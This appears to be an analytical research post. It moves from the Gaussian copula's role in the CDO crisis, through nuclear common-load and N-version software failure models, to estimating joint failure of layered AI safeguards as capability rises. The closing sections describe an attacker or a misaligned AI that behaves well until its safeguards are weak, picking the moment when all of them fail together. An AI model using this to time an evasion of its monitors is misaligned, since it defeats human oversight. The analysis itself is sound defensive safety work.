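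Trouble at two carmakers threatens an equity tranche, which takes the first losses, but barely affects the tranches above it. The episode is therefore evidence that the correlation parameter was unstable, rather than that the model lacked tail dependence. It also shows that the model's weaknesses were known at the time. Donnelly and Embrechts recall that the *Wall Street Journal* reported them on its front page that year. Of the five modellers who gave MacKenzie and Spears an opinion of the Gaussian copula before the main crisis, four were critical. Neither the losses nor the publicity led to widespread change in how banks modelled CDOs.

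### The mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008

The worst losses came from CDOs whose pools contained other securities, mostly tranches of pools of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). MacKenzie cites an October 2008 International Monetary Fund estimate of $290 billion in losses on these CDOs, the largest category in a total of $1.4 trillion. Heitfield, writing around the time of the crisis, distinguishes high-grade CDOs, which generally held securities rated A− or better, from mezzanine CDOs, which held lower-rated ones. A bank could fill a mezzanine CDO with BBB mortgage securities and sell most of it as AAA.

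This was possible because the agencies assumed a modest correlation. Standard & Poor's used 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used a similar one. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made mezzanine CDOs uneconomic to build. Around 2006, analysts at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages directly, out of curiosity, and found a correlation of around 0.8. They considered their method simplistic and were not responsible for rating these CDOs, so they never wrote it up.

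MacKenzie attributes the gap to the rating agencies counting the benefit of diversification twice. Each mortgage security already pooled loans from different regions, which averaged out risks such as one borrower's illness or a slump in one city. The main risk left was a nationwide fall in house prices, to which all the securities were exposed. The agencies then assumed that combining the securities in a CDO would average out much of the remaining risk, but little of it could be. They did analyse the underlying debts directly when rating CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs, and that market stayed much smaller.

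Historical default rates gave little warning of the crisis. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes Standard & Poor's cumulative default rates for mortgage securities up to September 2007, which were 0.04% for those first rated AAA and 1.09% for those first rated BBB. MacKenzie found that only a few AAA subprime securities defaulted in the crisis, but many BBB ones did, and the mezzanine CDOs built from those BBB securities failed en masse.

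According to Fideres, a consultancy, CDOs of this kind from 2006 that Standard & Poor's rated AAA defaulted at 5,000 times the predicted rate. This figure is second-hand, and the ratio is so large partly because the predicted rate was so small. The realised rate cannot exceed 100%, so the predicted rate must have been 0.02% or less.

Even an accurate model of defaults would have missed the danger to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold protection on the safest tranches. In its 2006 annual report, AIG called the likelihood of having to pay "remote, even in severe recessionary market scenarios." Donnelly and Embrechts note that as late as March 2009 defaults had caused no losses on those contracts. But AIG had also promised to post collateral if the market value of the tranches fell. By the end of September 2008 it had posted $32.8 billion on its whole portfolio of such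 protection, and the US government had stepped in to prevent its bankruptcy.

### The dispute over blame

*The formula that killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009) is the best-known account of the copula's role. Salmon argues that Li's formula reduced correlation to a single constant, which its users estimated from less than a decade of default insurance prices, during which house prices soared. When house prices fell, so many borrowers defaulted together that the estimate was useless. Salmon blames the formula less than the title suggests. He reports that experts had warned banks about it, and quotes a former rating agency employee who says Li can't be blamed for how bankers used it.

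Part of Salmon's account does not match how the agencies worked. Li's paper uses market prices to find each borrower's default probability and takes the correlation from asset values. MacKenzie found that the agencies based their correlations for mortgage securities largely on judgement and on their own past rating changes. Salmon's wider criticism still holds, because the agencies' records also came from a period when house prices rose almost continuously.

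Donnelly and Embrechts call the attacks on the model "entirely unjustified" and compare blaming Li to blaming Einstein's E = mc² for the atomic bomb. Years before the crisis, academics had pointed out that the Gaussian copula lacks tail dependence and had published alternatives. This is a good defence of Li, but it is less reassuring about the institutions, which kept using a model whose flaws they had every opportunity to know.

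In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) describe the Gaussian copula as a family of models that different people adapted for different purposes. The derivatives departments of investment banks used the most developed versions and made losses that their banks could survive. The ruinous losses came through the rating agencies, which mostly used simpler versions that covered a single period.

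Sellers also exploited the agencies' models. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still qualify for a large AAA tranche. The market usually considers the highest-yielding securities the riskiest, so this search favoured securities whose risk the models understated.

Rating agencies did not always follow their own models. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than one agency's model implied. CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. A different copula could not have prevented errors that analysts introduced after running the model.

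### How much a better copula would have repaired

Apart from these adjustments, the ratings could be wrong in three ways. The copula had too thin a tail, the correlation came from calm years, and so did the individual default rates. A simple calculation shows how much each error matters. In a very large pool, the one-factor model gives the probability that more than a share x of the securities default as

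P(share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

where p is each security's default probability. The table applies this to a senior tranche that loses money once a fifth of the pool has defaulted, assuming that investors recover nothing from a default. The row for the t copula uses the same one-factor structure, with the shared random divisor that gives that copula its fatter tail.

| Dependence between the securities | Chance of a senior loss if each defaults with probability 1% | Chance of a senior loss if each defaults with probability 10% |
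|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 0.15% | 14.6% |
| Student t copula, ν = 4, correlation 0.3 | 1.1% | 16.6% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.8 | 1.5% | 15.6% |

Historically, about 1% of BBB mortgage securities have defaulted. At that rate, switching to the t copula makes a senior loss about seven times as likely, which is nearly as large a change as raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8. The probability of a senior loss becomes 1.1%, close to the BBB default rate, so an agency that trusted this model could hardly have rated the tranche AAA. This supports Donnelly and Embrechts's belief that many companies would have avoided senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or t copula.

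If the true default probability was 10%, however, the chance of a senior loss was about 15% under all three assumptions. An agency that assumed a 1% default probability would have underestimated that chance by a factor of at least ten, whichever of the three it used. Switching to a fatter-tailed copula alone might have stopped many of the deals, but the agency would still have greatly underestimated the losses on those that went ahead. It would also have had difficulty estimating ν, because data from calm years contain few joint extremes.

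One crisis cannot show exactly how much each error contributed. If each security has a 1% default probability, the chance that half the pool defaults is about one in 92,000 under the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.3, one in 840 under the t copula, and one in 215 under the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8. Such an outcome could therefore reflect either a very bad year for individually sound securities or securities much weaker than their ratings suggested. There is separate evidence that individual default rates had risen. Donnelly and Embrechts describe how lenders relaxed their standards once they could sell their loans on, which made new mortgages riskier than those in the historical record.

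### What carries over to AI safeguards

The parts of the case correspond fairly closely to the problem of judging a set of safeguards.

| In a mortgage CDO | In a set of AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| A loan or security defaults | A safeguard fails |
| Senior holders lose money once a fifth of the pool has defaulted | Harm occurs once every safeguard has failed |
| House prices affect all the loans | The AI system's capability may affect all the safeguards |
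| The default records come from years of rising prices | The test results come from less capable systems |
| An agency rates the senior tranche AAA | A developer concludes that the safeguards together are sufficient |

Misjudging individual default rates may be the most important error for AI developers to avoid repeating. If a developer measures each safeguard's failure rate on a weaker system and the rate is ten times higher on a stronger one, a sophisticated model of how the failures are related will not correct the estimate.

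Developers can also count the benefit of diversification twice. Suppose a monitor consists of two language models and misses an action only when both models miss it. In Yang's tests, two such judges missed the same 5.2% of actions. Those actions are probably hard for language models in general, so a developer who adds a third language model as a separate layer should expect it to miss many of them too.

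The correlation skew also has a counterpart in AI safeguards. In the earlier example of three safeguards with a rare extreme regime, a Gaussian copula needs a latent correlation of about 0.41 to match how often each pair fails together, but about 0.6 to match how often all three do. A developer with enough data to detect that difference would know that the Gaussian copula is wrong.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A CDO may contain hundreds of loans, so the risks specific to each loan average out and the shared factor determines almost the whole loss. Developers use only a handful of safeguards, so each one's particular weaknesses matter. This can be an advantage, because a single safeguard that still works at high capability can prevent the harm, whereas one sound loan cannot protect a senior tranche. A few safeguards are also easier to examine than a CDO built from other CDOs,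 which Donnelly and Embrechts estimate could depend on 22,500 bonds.

Traders also had market prices, which were often misleading but exposed the correlation skew and showed on particular days that the model no longer fitted. Nobody trades insurance against the joint failure of AI safeguards, so a developer who modelled that risk badly would get no such warning and would have to find the problem through testing.

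Finally, nobody chose when the loans would default. The closest thing to an opponent was the banks that searched for pools to exploit the rating models, but they chose the pools before selling the securities and had no control over house prices. Someone attacking an AI system, or a system trying to evade its own safeguards, could look for the demand on which all the safeguards were most likely to fail together. The joint failure rate could then be far higher on the chosen demands than on ordinary ones.

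## Modelling safeguards that face the same load

An analyst can model the dependence between safeguards by identifying a condition that strains all of them, which reliability engineers call a *common load*, describing how each safeguard responds to it, and calculating the dependence that results. Banks using the Gaussian copula, by contrast, could quantify how closely defaults were related without modelling house prices or anything else that might cause them. For AI safeguards, the main candidate for a common load is the AI system's capability, although capability may not vary between demands in the way these models assume.

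### Common loads in nuclear engineering

A nuclear plant may have eight identical valves for a job that needs four, so its engineers want to know how often many of them fail at once. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) explains such an event by its root cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, and its coupling mechanism. The coupling mechanism is the way the cause reaches several components, such as through a shared room or maintenance crew.

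Among the standard models for these events is the common load model, which Tuomas Mankamo introduced in 1977. Mankamo (2017), in *Extended Common Load Model*, describes it in terms of stress and resistance. On each demand, one common stress S acts on every component, and component i fails if S exceeds its resistance Rᵢ. The resistances vary independently, so the probability that m particular components all fail is

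P(m fail) = ∫ f(x) F(x)^m dx

where f is the probability density of the stress and F(x) is the probability that a component's resistance is below x. If the resistances are nearly equal, a stress that defeats one component usually defeats the others. If they are widely spread, it often doesn't.

In Mankamo's formulation, the stress S includes physical forces as well as anything that weakens all the components equally, so a design flaw common to every valve has the same effect as a surge in pressure.

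The original model used normal distributions for stress and resistance and had two parameters, one for the overall failure rate and one for the correlation. The model worked for small groups of components, but it did not reproduce how often many components failed together in groups as large as the twelve safety valves on each reactor at the Olkiluoto plant in Finland. Mankamo extended it for that plant in the late 1980s. After trying several alternatives, including extreme-value distributions, Mankamo settled on a load made of two normal parts. The base part produces most single failures. The extreme part typically produces only 1% to 5% of them but has a much higher correlation. Mankamo interprets the extreme part as environmental shocks, hidden design faults or systematic maintenance errors.

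The table shows the fitted model for a group of ten pilot valves, which open the plant's main valves. The data came from 34 tests and real demands.

| Number of particular valves | Probability that all of them fail | Share due to the extreme part | Chance that the last one fails if the others have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 7.5% | – |
| 2 | 0.82% | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 50% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 80% | 77% |
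| 10 | 0.11% | 97% | 94% |

If the valves failed independently, all ten would fail on about one demand in a hundred trillion, but in the fitted model they all fail on about one in 940. The extreme part of the model hardly affects the failure rate of a single valve but accounts for nearly all the failures of all ten together. The three-safeguard example with a rare extreme regime shows the same pattern, but this model is fitted to real equipment.

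The model fits well where there are data. It gives a 22.5% chance that at least one valve fails and a 2.0% chance that at least four do, compared with 22.1% and 2.1% in the records. Its figure for all ten valves has much weaker support, because the records contain only 0.05 of such an event, with analysts counting an ambiguous incident as a fraction of an event. Still, Mankamo reports finding a marked extreme part in every case with enough data to look for one.

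### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 used a two-program variant that disconnected the system whenever the programs disagreed.

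Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why such programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from this population fail independently on any given input, but some inputs are harder than others. Averaged over all inputs,

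P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate. The product rule gives only p², so it is correct only if every input is equally hard. For n programs, the probability that all fail is E[θⁿ].

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

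Failures can be far from independent even if no input is very hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is about one in 5,000. Two programs fail together about 145 times as often as the product rule predicts. A majority vote needs 17 such programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas under the product rule five would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies from input to input.

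Knight and Leveson reported the most famous test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984, Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

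The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If failures at these rates had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 cases, and three or more on less than one. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases and three or more on 704, including two cases on which eight failed.

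Many of these shared failures came from similar mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities also failed together, so separating the teams did not make their failures independent. The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless.

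In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

These failures look more like one shared fault than like varying difficulty. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The main mistake was to use the circle passing through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. A majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.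 But 419 is also the number of coincident failures within each of the three languages, so it is probably the number of cases that expose the shared fault. Voting cannot remove those failures if most of the programs voting have the fault.

### Three AI safeguards under one load

The same approach works for AI safeguards. Let L be the load on a given demand, and let εᵢ be the variation specific to safeguard i, such as a gap in a monitor's training data that happens to matter for this demand. Safeguard i fails when

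L + εᵢ > 3

In this illustration, the εᵢ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter. At a given load L, each safeguard fails with probability Φ((L − 3)/0.6), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability that three safeguards all fail is the cube of this value.

| Load | One safeguard fails | All three fail |
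|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 0.863 |

As load rises from 2 to 4, the individual failure rate increases twentyfold and the joint failure rate about 7,900-fold. The product rule is exact at each load, but it gives the wrong joint failure rate when an analyst multiplies individual failure rates averaged over a mixture of loads, or uses rates measured at load 2 to estimate joint failure at load 4.

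Real safeguards may respond differently to the same load. Mankamo faced a similar problem when Olkiluoto added valves of a newer design, and assumed that only a fraction of the causes of failure applied to both designs. An analyst can give each AI safeguard its own threshold and its own sensitivity to the load. Adding a fourth safeguard that failed on 5% of demands regardless of load would cut the joint failure rate at load 4 from 0.863 to 0.043. The same reduction would take about sixty more safeguards like the original three.

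### When a shared load produces tail dependence

Whether safeguards exposed to the same load have tail dependence depends on the load's distribution.

Suppose first that the load is normal with standard deviation 1. The stresses on two safeguards, L + ε₁ and L + ε₂, are then jointly normal with a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.6²), about 0.74. They have a Gaussian copula, so λ is 0.

Now let the load be exponential with mean 1, so that P(L > x) = e^(−x). For a high threshold x,

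P(one given safeguard fails) ≈ e^(−x) E[e^(ε₁)]

P(both fail) ≈ e^(−x) E[e^(min(ε₁, ε₂))]

The second line contains the smaller of the two variations because both safeguards fail only if the less strained one does. Dividing it by the first removes x altogether, and for normal variation with standard deviation σ the result is

λ = 2Φ(−σ/√2) = 2Φ(−0.6/√2) ≈ 0.67

However strong the safeguards become, the second still fails in about two thirds of the cases in which the first fails.

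Finally, suppose that the load follows a power law, so that P(L > x) is proportional to x^(−a) for some positive a. When such a load exceeds a high threshold, the excess is typically proportional to the threshold. As the threshold rises, the excess becomes much larger than the differences between the safeguards, so a load that defeats one almost always defeats the other, and λ is 1.

Krupskii, Huser and Genton (2015), in *Factor Copula Models for Replicated Spatial Data*, prove that for a broad family of loads combined with normal variation, λ is 0 if the load's tail is lighter than exponential and 1 if it is heavier. A power law is therefore sufficient for a λ of 1 but not necessary. An exponential tail is the borderline case, and the calculation above shows that it can give a λ above 0. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* wrongly states that an exponential factor always gives a λ of 0.

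The table compares the three loads at realistic failure rates, with a = 3 for the power law. Each load has a standard deviation of 1, so the ordinary correlation between two safeguards' stresses is 0.74 in every row.

| Load | Second fails when first does, if each fails on 1% of demands | If each fails on 0.1% | If each fails on 0.01% | Limit λ | All three fail when a given one does, if each fails on 1% |
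|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30% | 19% | 12% | 0 | 16% |
| Exponential | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 55% |
| Power law | 81% | 91% | 96% | 100% | 74% |

Tail dependence (λ) depends on the size of large jumps in load relative to the differences between safeguards. When an exponential load with mean 1 exceeds a threshold, it does so by 1 on average. With this load, λ is 0.94 if the standard deviation of the safeguards' own variation is 0.1, 0.48 if it is 1, and 0.16 if it is 2. Making safeguards more different from one another can therefore greatly reduce tail dependence when jumps in load are moderate. Under a power-law load, normally distributed variation of any fixed size only delays the approach to a λ of 1.

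The value of 1 also requires that a safeguard's own variation rarely be extreme. In *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, a model with heavy tails in both the shared factor and the individual variation has less tail dependence as the individual variation grows, because an extreme stress usually comes from one very large contribution, either from the load or from the safeguard's own variation. If both follow power laws with the same exponent, λ is the share of extreme failures that the load causes. A weakness specific to one safeguard may occasionally disable it, but does not make the others fail at the same time.

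### Telling a load from a shock or a change of regime

A load that varies continuously is only one way to produce joint failures. They can also come from a common shock, or from a mixture of regimes like the one in the three-safeguard example. The same formula covers all three. Let q be the failure rate of each safeguard under the conditions of a particular demand, and assume that the safeguards fail independently once those conditions are fixed. Then

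P(all n fail) = E[qⁿ]

and the models differ only in how q varies.

| Model | Values of q | Effect of adding similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Common shock | 1 during the shock and a low constant otherwise | Joint failure falls towards the frequency of the shock, but no lower |
| Mixture of regimes | A few fixed levels, such as 0.9 and 0.009 | Joint failure eventually falls by a constant fraction, set by the worst regime |
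| Continuous load | Anything from near 0 to near 1 | Each addition helps less than the one before, because the remaining joint failures come from higher loads |

The models also differ in how much a developer gains by strengthening the safeguards. If a developer improves two safeguards until each fails on 0.01% of demands instead of 1%, joint failure becomes about 240 times rarer under the normal load in the earlier table, 100 times rarer under the exponential load and 84 times rarer under the power law. A shock that bypasses both safeguards would remain just as frequent, so the developer would have to find and remove its cause.

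An analyst can look for a common load by grouping demands by a condition such as task difficulty or attacker skill. If the safeguards share a load, all their failure rates should rise gradually with that condition, and their failures should be almost uncorrelated within each group. The failures may also be nested, so that every demand that defeats a strong safeguard also defeats a weak one. For example, Knight and Leveson found two programs with the same geometrical fault, which made one fail on 231 cases and the other on only 37, all of which the first also failed.

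A shock, by contrast, makes the safeguards fail on exactly the same demands whatever their individual strengths, and partial failures are rare compared with complete ones. In Mankamo's model of the ten valves, for example, the failure of all ten is more likely than the failure of exactly nine. Investigators should also be able to trace the failures to a specific cause and coupling mechanism, as Ron and colleagues did with the circle mistake. A mixture of regimes is more plausible if the failure rates form separate clusters with little in between, especially if they change abruptly when some identifiable condition changes.

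The evidence may not be enough to separate failures caused by hard cases from those caused by a shared mechanism. When Yang tried to determine how much each contributed to the errors AI judges had in common, the answer depended heavily on how difficulty was measured. If a hidden fault makes the judges miss certain cases, a measure based on their failures will count those cases as difficult. An analyst therefore needs a measure of load that does not depend on the failures of the safeguards under study.

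A set of safeguards may face shocks as well as a load. When the data contain unusually many complete failures, Mankamo advises modelling the special causes of those failures separately and fitting the load model to the remaining data. For AI safeguards, this would mean giving a stolen administrator password its own probability instead of treating it as an extreme value of capability.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each software version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If developers improve several safeguards against the same test set, they may remove the failures that differ between safeguards and leave the ones that all of them share.

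### How much depends on the assumed load

A load model is only as reliable as the load distribution it assumes. Three loads with the same standard deviation, combined with the same variation between safeguards, gave values of λ from 0 to 1. Mankamo acknowledges that many combinations of stress and resistance distributions can reproduce the same pattern of failures. An analyst who chooses a normal load for convenience makes the same assumption as one who chooses a Gaussian copula, but describes it in causal terms.

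The objection is right about λ, but λ matters less than this range suggests once the model is fitted to data. If the standard deviation of the safeguards' own variation is 0.23 instead of 0.6, a normal load matches the exponential load at a failure rate of 1%, with the second safeguard failing in 67% of the first's failures. At a failure rate of 0.01%, that share is 53% under the normal load and still 67% under the exponential. λ is 0 for the normal model and 0.67 for the exponential, yet their predictions differ by a factor of only 1.3 after a hundredfold improvement in both safeguards.

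The frequency of very high loads is a more serious uncertainty. If each safeguard fails on 1% of demands and its own variation has a standard deviation of 0.6, a normally distributed load exceeds the threshold by at least one unit on 0.01% of demands. The figure is 0.3% for an exponential load and 0.6% for a power-law load. When the load is one unit above the threshold, three safeguards fail together 86% of the time. The three load distributions imply very different numbers of demands on which the safeguards are nearly useless, even though the individual failure rates are identical.

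More data of the same kind may not resolve this. Mankamo's estimate of the probability that at least five of eight pilot valves fail together has a 90% range of about 0.1% to 1.3%, and such estimates depend strongly on prior assumptions. When records contain few multiple failures, the best-fitting extreme part can even be zero. Mankamo does not take that as evidence that extreme loads are absent, and prefers to use a Bayesian estimate or, as a shortcut, the largest extreme part consistent with the data. Developers of AI safeguards could reasonably do the same, since a short record without joint failures is compatible with a wide range of extreme loads.

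A load model has an advantage over a copula because it separates how often each load occurs from how the safeguards respond to it. Developers can measure the response by testing at chosen loads. In the example, they could conclude that three safeguards would fail together 86% of the time at load 4, even if they did not know how often that load occurs.

That conclusion still requires tests at more than one load. A safeguard with a threshold of 3 and variation of 0.6 fails 4.8% of the time at load 2, and so does one with a threshold of 4 and variation of 1.2. At load 4, three safeguards of the first type fail together 86% of the time, but three of the second type fail together 12.5% of the time. Also testing at load 2.5 could distinguish the two types, because their individual failure rates there are 20% and 11%.

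## Whether high AI capability is a rare extreme, a steady shift or a chosen moment

Tail dependence describes the rare extremes of a fixed distribution, and high AI capability may not be such an extreme. A released model has the same underlying abilities on every demand, so it cannot become vastly more capable on one demand in a thousand. Its replacement will probably be more capable on nearly every demand. Attackers also seek out weak moments rather than waiting for them to occur by chance.

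"Extreme conditions" therefore has three possible readings, and each leads to a different calculation. Let J(x) be the probability that all the safeguards fail under conditions x, which include the system's capability and anything else that affects the load on the safeguards.

| Reading | Source of the extreme conditions | Risk of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rare draw | Chance, within a fixed mix of demands | Average of J(x) over all demands |
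| Shift | Rising capability, which changes the whole mix | Average of J(x) over the demands that arise at capability c |
| Chosen moment | An opponent who looks for them | Largest J(x) that the opponent can find |

### Extreme conditions that arrive by chance

The mathematics of joint extremes applies directly to a single system that faces unusual demands. The model stays the same, but the load on its safeguards varies with the length of the task, the system's tools and permissions, and how unfamiliar the request is. An AI agent that deletes a database by mistake probably does so under a rare combination of these conditions, which nobody chose.

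An analyst could also treat capability itself as the random draw, for example by giving the next model a 0.1% chance of being far more capable than its tests suggested. This leaves the average risk unchanged but concentrates the failures in one rare case. The three safeguards from the opening example all fail together with probability 0.729 in the extreme regime and almost never outside it. If the system meets 10,000 demands and each has its own 0.1% chance of being extreme, the expected number of joint failures is about seven, and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. If a single draw instead makes the model extreme on every demand or on none, the expected number is still about seven, but the chance of at least one is only 0.9%. Most of the expected failures then come from the 0.1% case, in which about 7,300 occur.

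If a single joint failure would be catastrophic, the second arrangement is more than a hundred times safer. It is also much harder to learn from, because the developer sees either almost no joint failures or a great many. A joint failure rate per demand is therefore incomplete unless the analyst also says which demands share a draw.

The 0.1% is the doubtful part of this calculation. It might be reasonable if the capabilities of successive models varied around a constant level, but they have been rising.

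### What a shift does to joint failure

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and 149 for its o3, from 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. That put it 25 points ahead of o3, which was among the strongest models when it came out.

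The load model can illustrate the effect of such a trend. Its three safeguards have a threshold of 3, and we let the average of the normal load rise by 1, an arbitrary amount, with each generation of AI models.

| Average load | Demands with a load above 3 | One given safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.5% | 0.064% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 8.4% |
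| 3 | 50% | 50% | 32% |

A load that is extreme for the first generation is average for the fourth, where joint failure is 500 times as common. The usual measures of dependence are the same in every row, with a latent correlation of 0.74 between any two safeguards and a λ of zero. As with the mortgage ratings, an estimate that combined a perfect copula with outdated individual failure rates would miss the entire increase.

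If capability shifts steadily, the quantity to estimate is P(all fail | c), the joint failure rate at a stated capability. A limiting coefficient over last year's demands is not much use for this. Dependence still matters, because the joint failure rate in the last row is 32%, much higher than the 12.5% the product rule gives. But most of the change in the joint rate comes from the individual failure rates.

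### How fast capability is moving

To apply this, a developer needs to know how far capability will shift with the next model, and recent trends make that hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

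Those three measures all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so it could have missed a change. Still, capability may well be rising at different speeds across the abilities that put safeguards under stress.

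An even sharper change appears in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using the measure in shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

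The reason for this change is disputed. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data. If gw is right, the burst may soon end, whereas a speed-up from AI doing AI research could continue. In both cases, anyone deciding whether last year's safeguard tests still apply faces a new model unusually far from the tested ones.

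Industry-wide curves can also hide the steps that matter to a particular developer. In a comment about the Capabilities Index, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025 (the comment is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page started in 2024). On this account, each company sped up once, and the industry's leading edge looked smoother because the lead passed from one to the other. A developer's safeguards have to withstand its own next model, so the relevant step is the one between its own successive models.

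### Why a capability score is not yet a load

Whether capability has moved smoothly or in jumps depends on the measure. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica points out that they were 22 points apart on the Capabilities Index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by trial and reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives this as a drawback of using loss to set limits on AI development.

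The index has weaknesses of its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that models can complete with the length implied by their benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but the gap is also a problem for anyone who wants to use a benchmark score as the load on a set of safeguards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming harder.

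Nobody has worked out how many points on any index correspond to one unit of load. Fable 5.2's five-point lead might barely affect a monitor, or it might include the one ability that defeats it. Mowshowitz quotes a related remark about OpenAI's loss data by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The trends are good evidence that the distribution is shifting, but developers have to test the safeguards on each new model to find out which row of the load table it is in.

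This also affects proposals to slow the shift. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. In the load model, this means holding the average load constant while the safeguards' thresholds catch up. But a limit on loss alone would have allowed the move from GPT-4o to o3. It would also encourage companies to seek gains from reinforcement learning instead, which Lorica notes has alignment problems of its own.

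### An opponent who picks the moment

An opponent looking for a way through the safeguards can choose when to act, so neither an average over demands nor a trend in capability describes the risk they pose. In the opening example, the three safeguards fail together on 0.073% of random demands, but an opponent who can recognise the extreme regime and acts only then succeeds 73% of the time. If the regime were ten times as rare, the average risk would fall about tenfold, but the opponent's chance of success would stay at 73%. The opponent would have to wait longer, though at thousands of demands a day the wait might not be long.

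Success on this scale requires good information. If the opponent recognises 90% of extreme demands but also mistakes 1% of ordinary demands for extreme ones, most attempts take place under ordinary conditions, because ordinary demands are much more common. Only about 6% of attempts then succeed. Keeping an opponent from knowing when the safeguards are weak can therefore reduce the risk twelvefold without improving any safeguard.

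The opponent may be a person or the AI system itself. A *misaligned* system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed. The record would then contain no joint failures at any lower level of capability, whatever the true value of J(x) for a hostile system. A human attacker usually leaves more evidence, because people attack current systems all the time and often fail.

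### Does correlation matter against an opponent?

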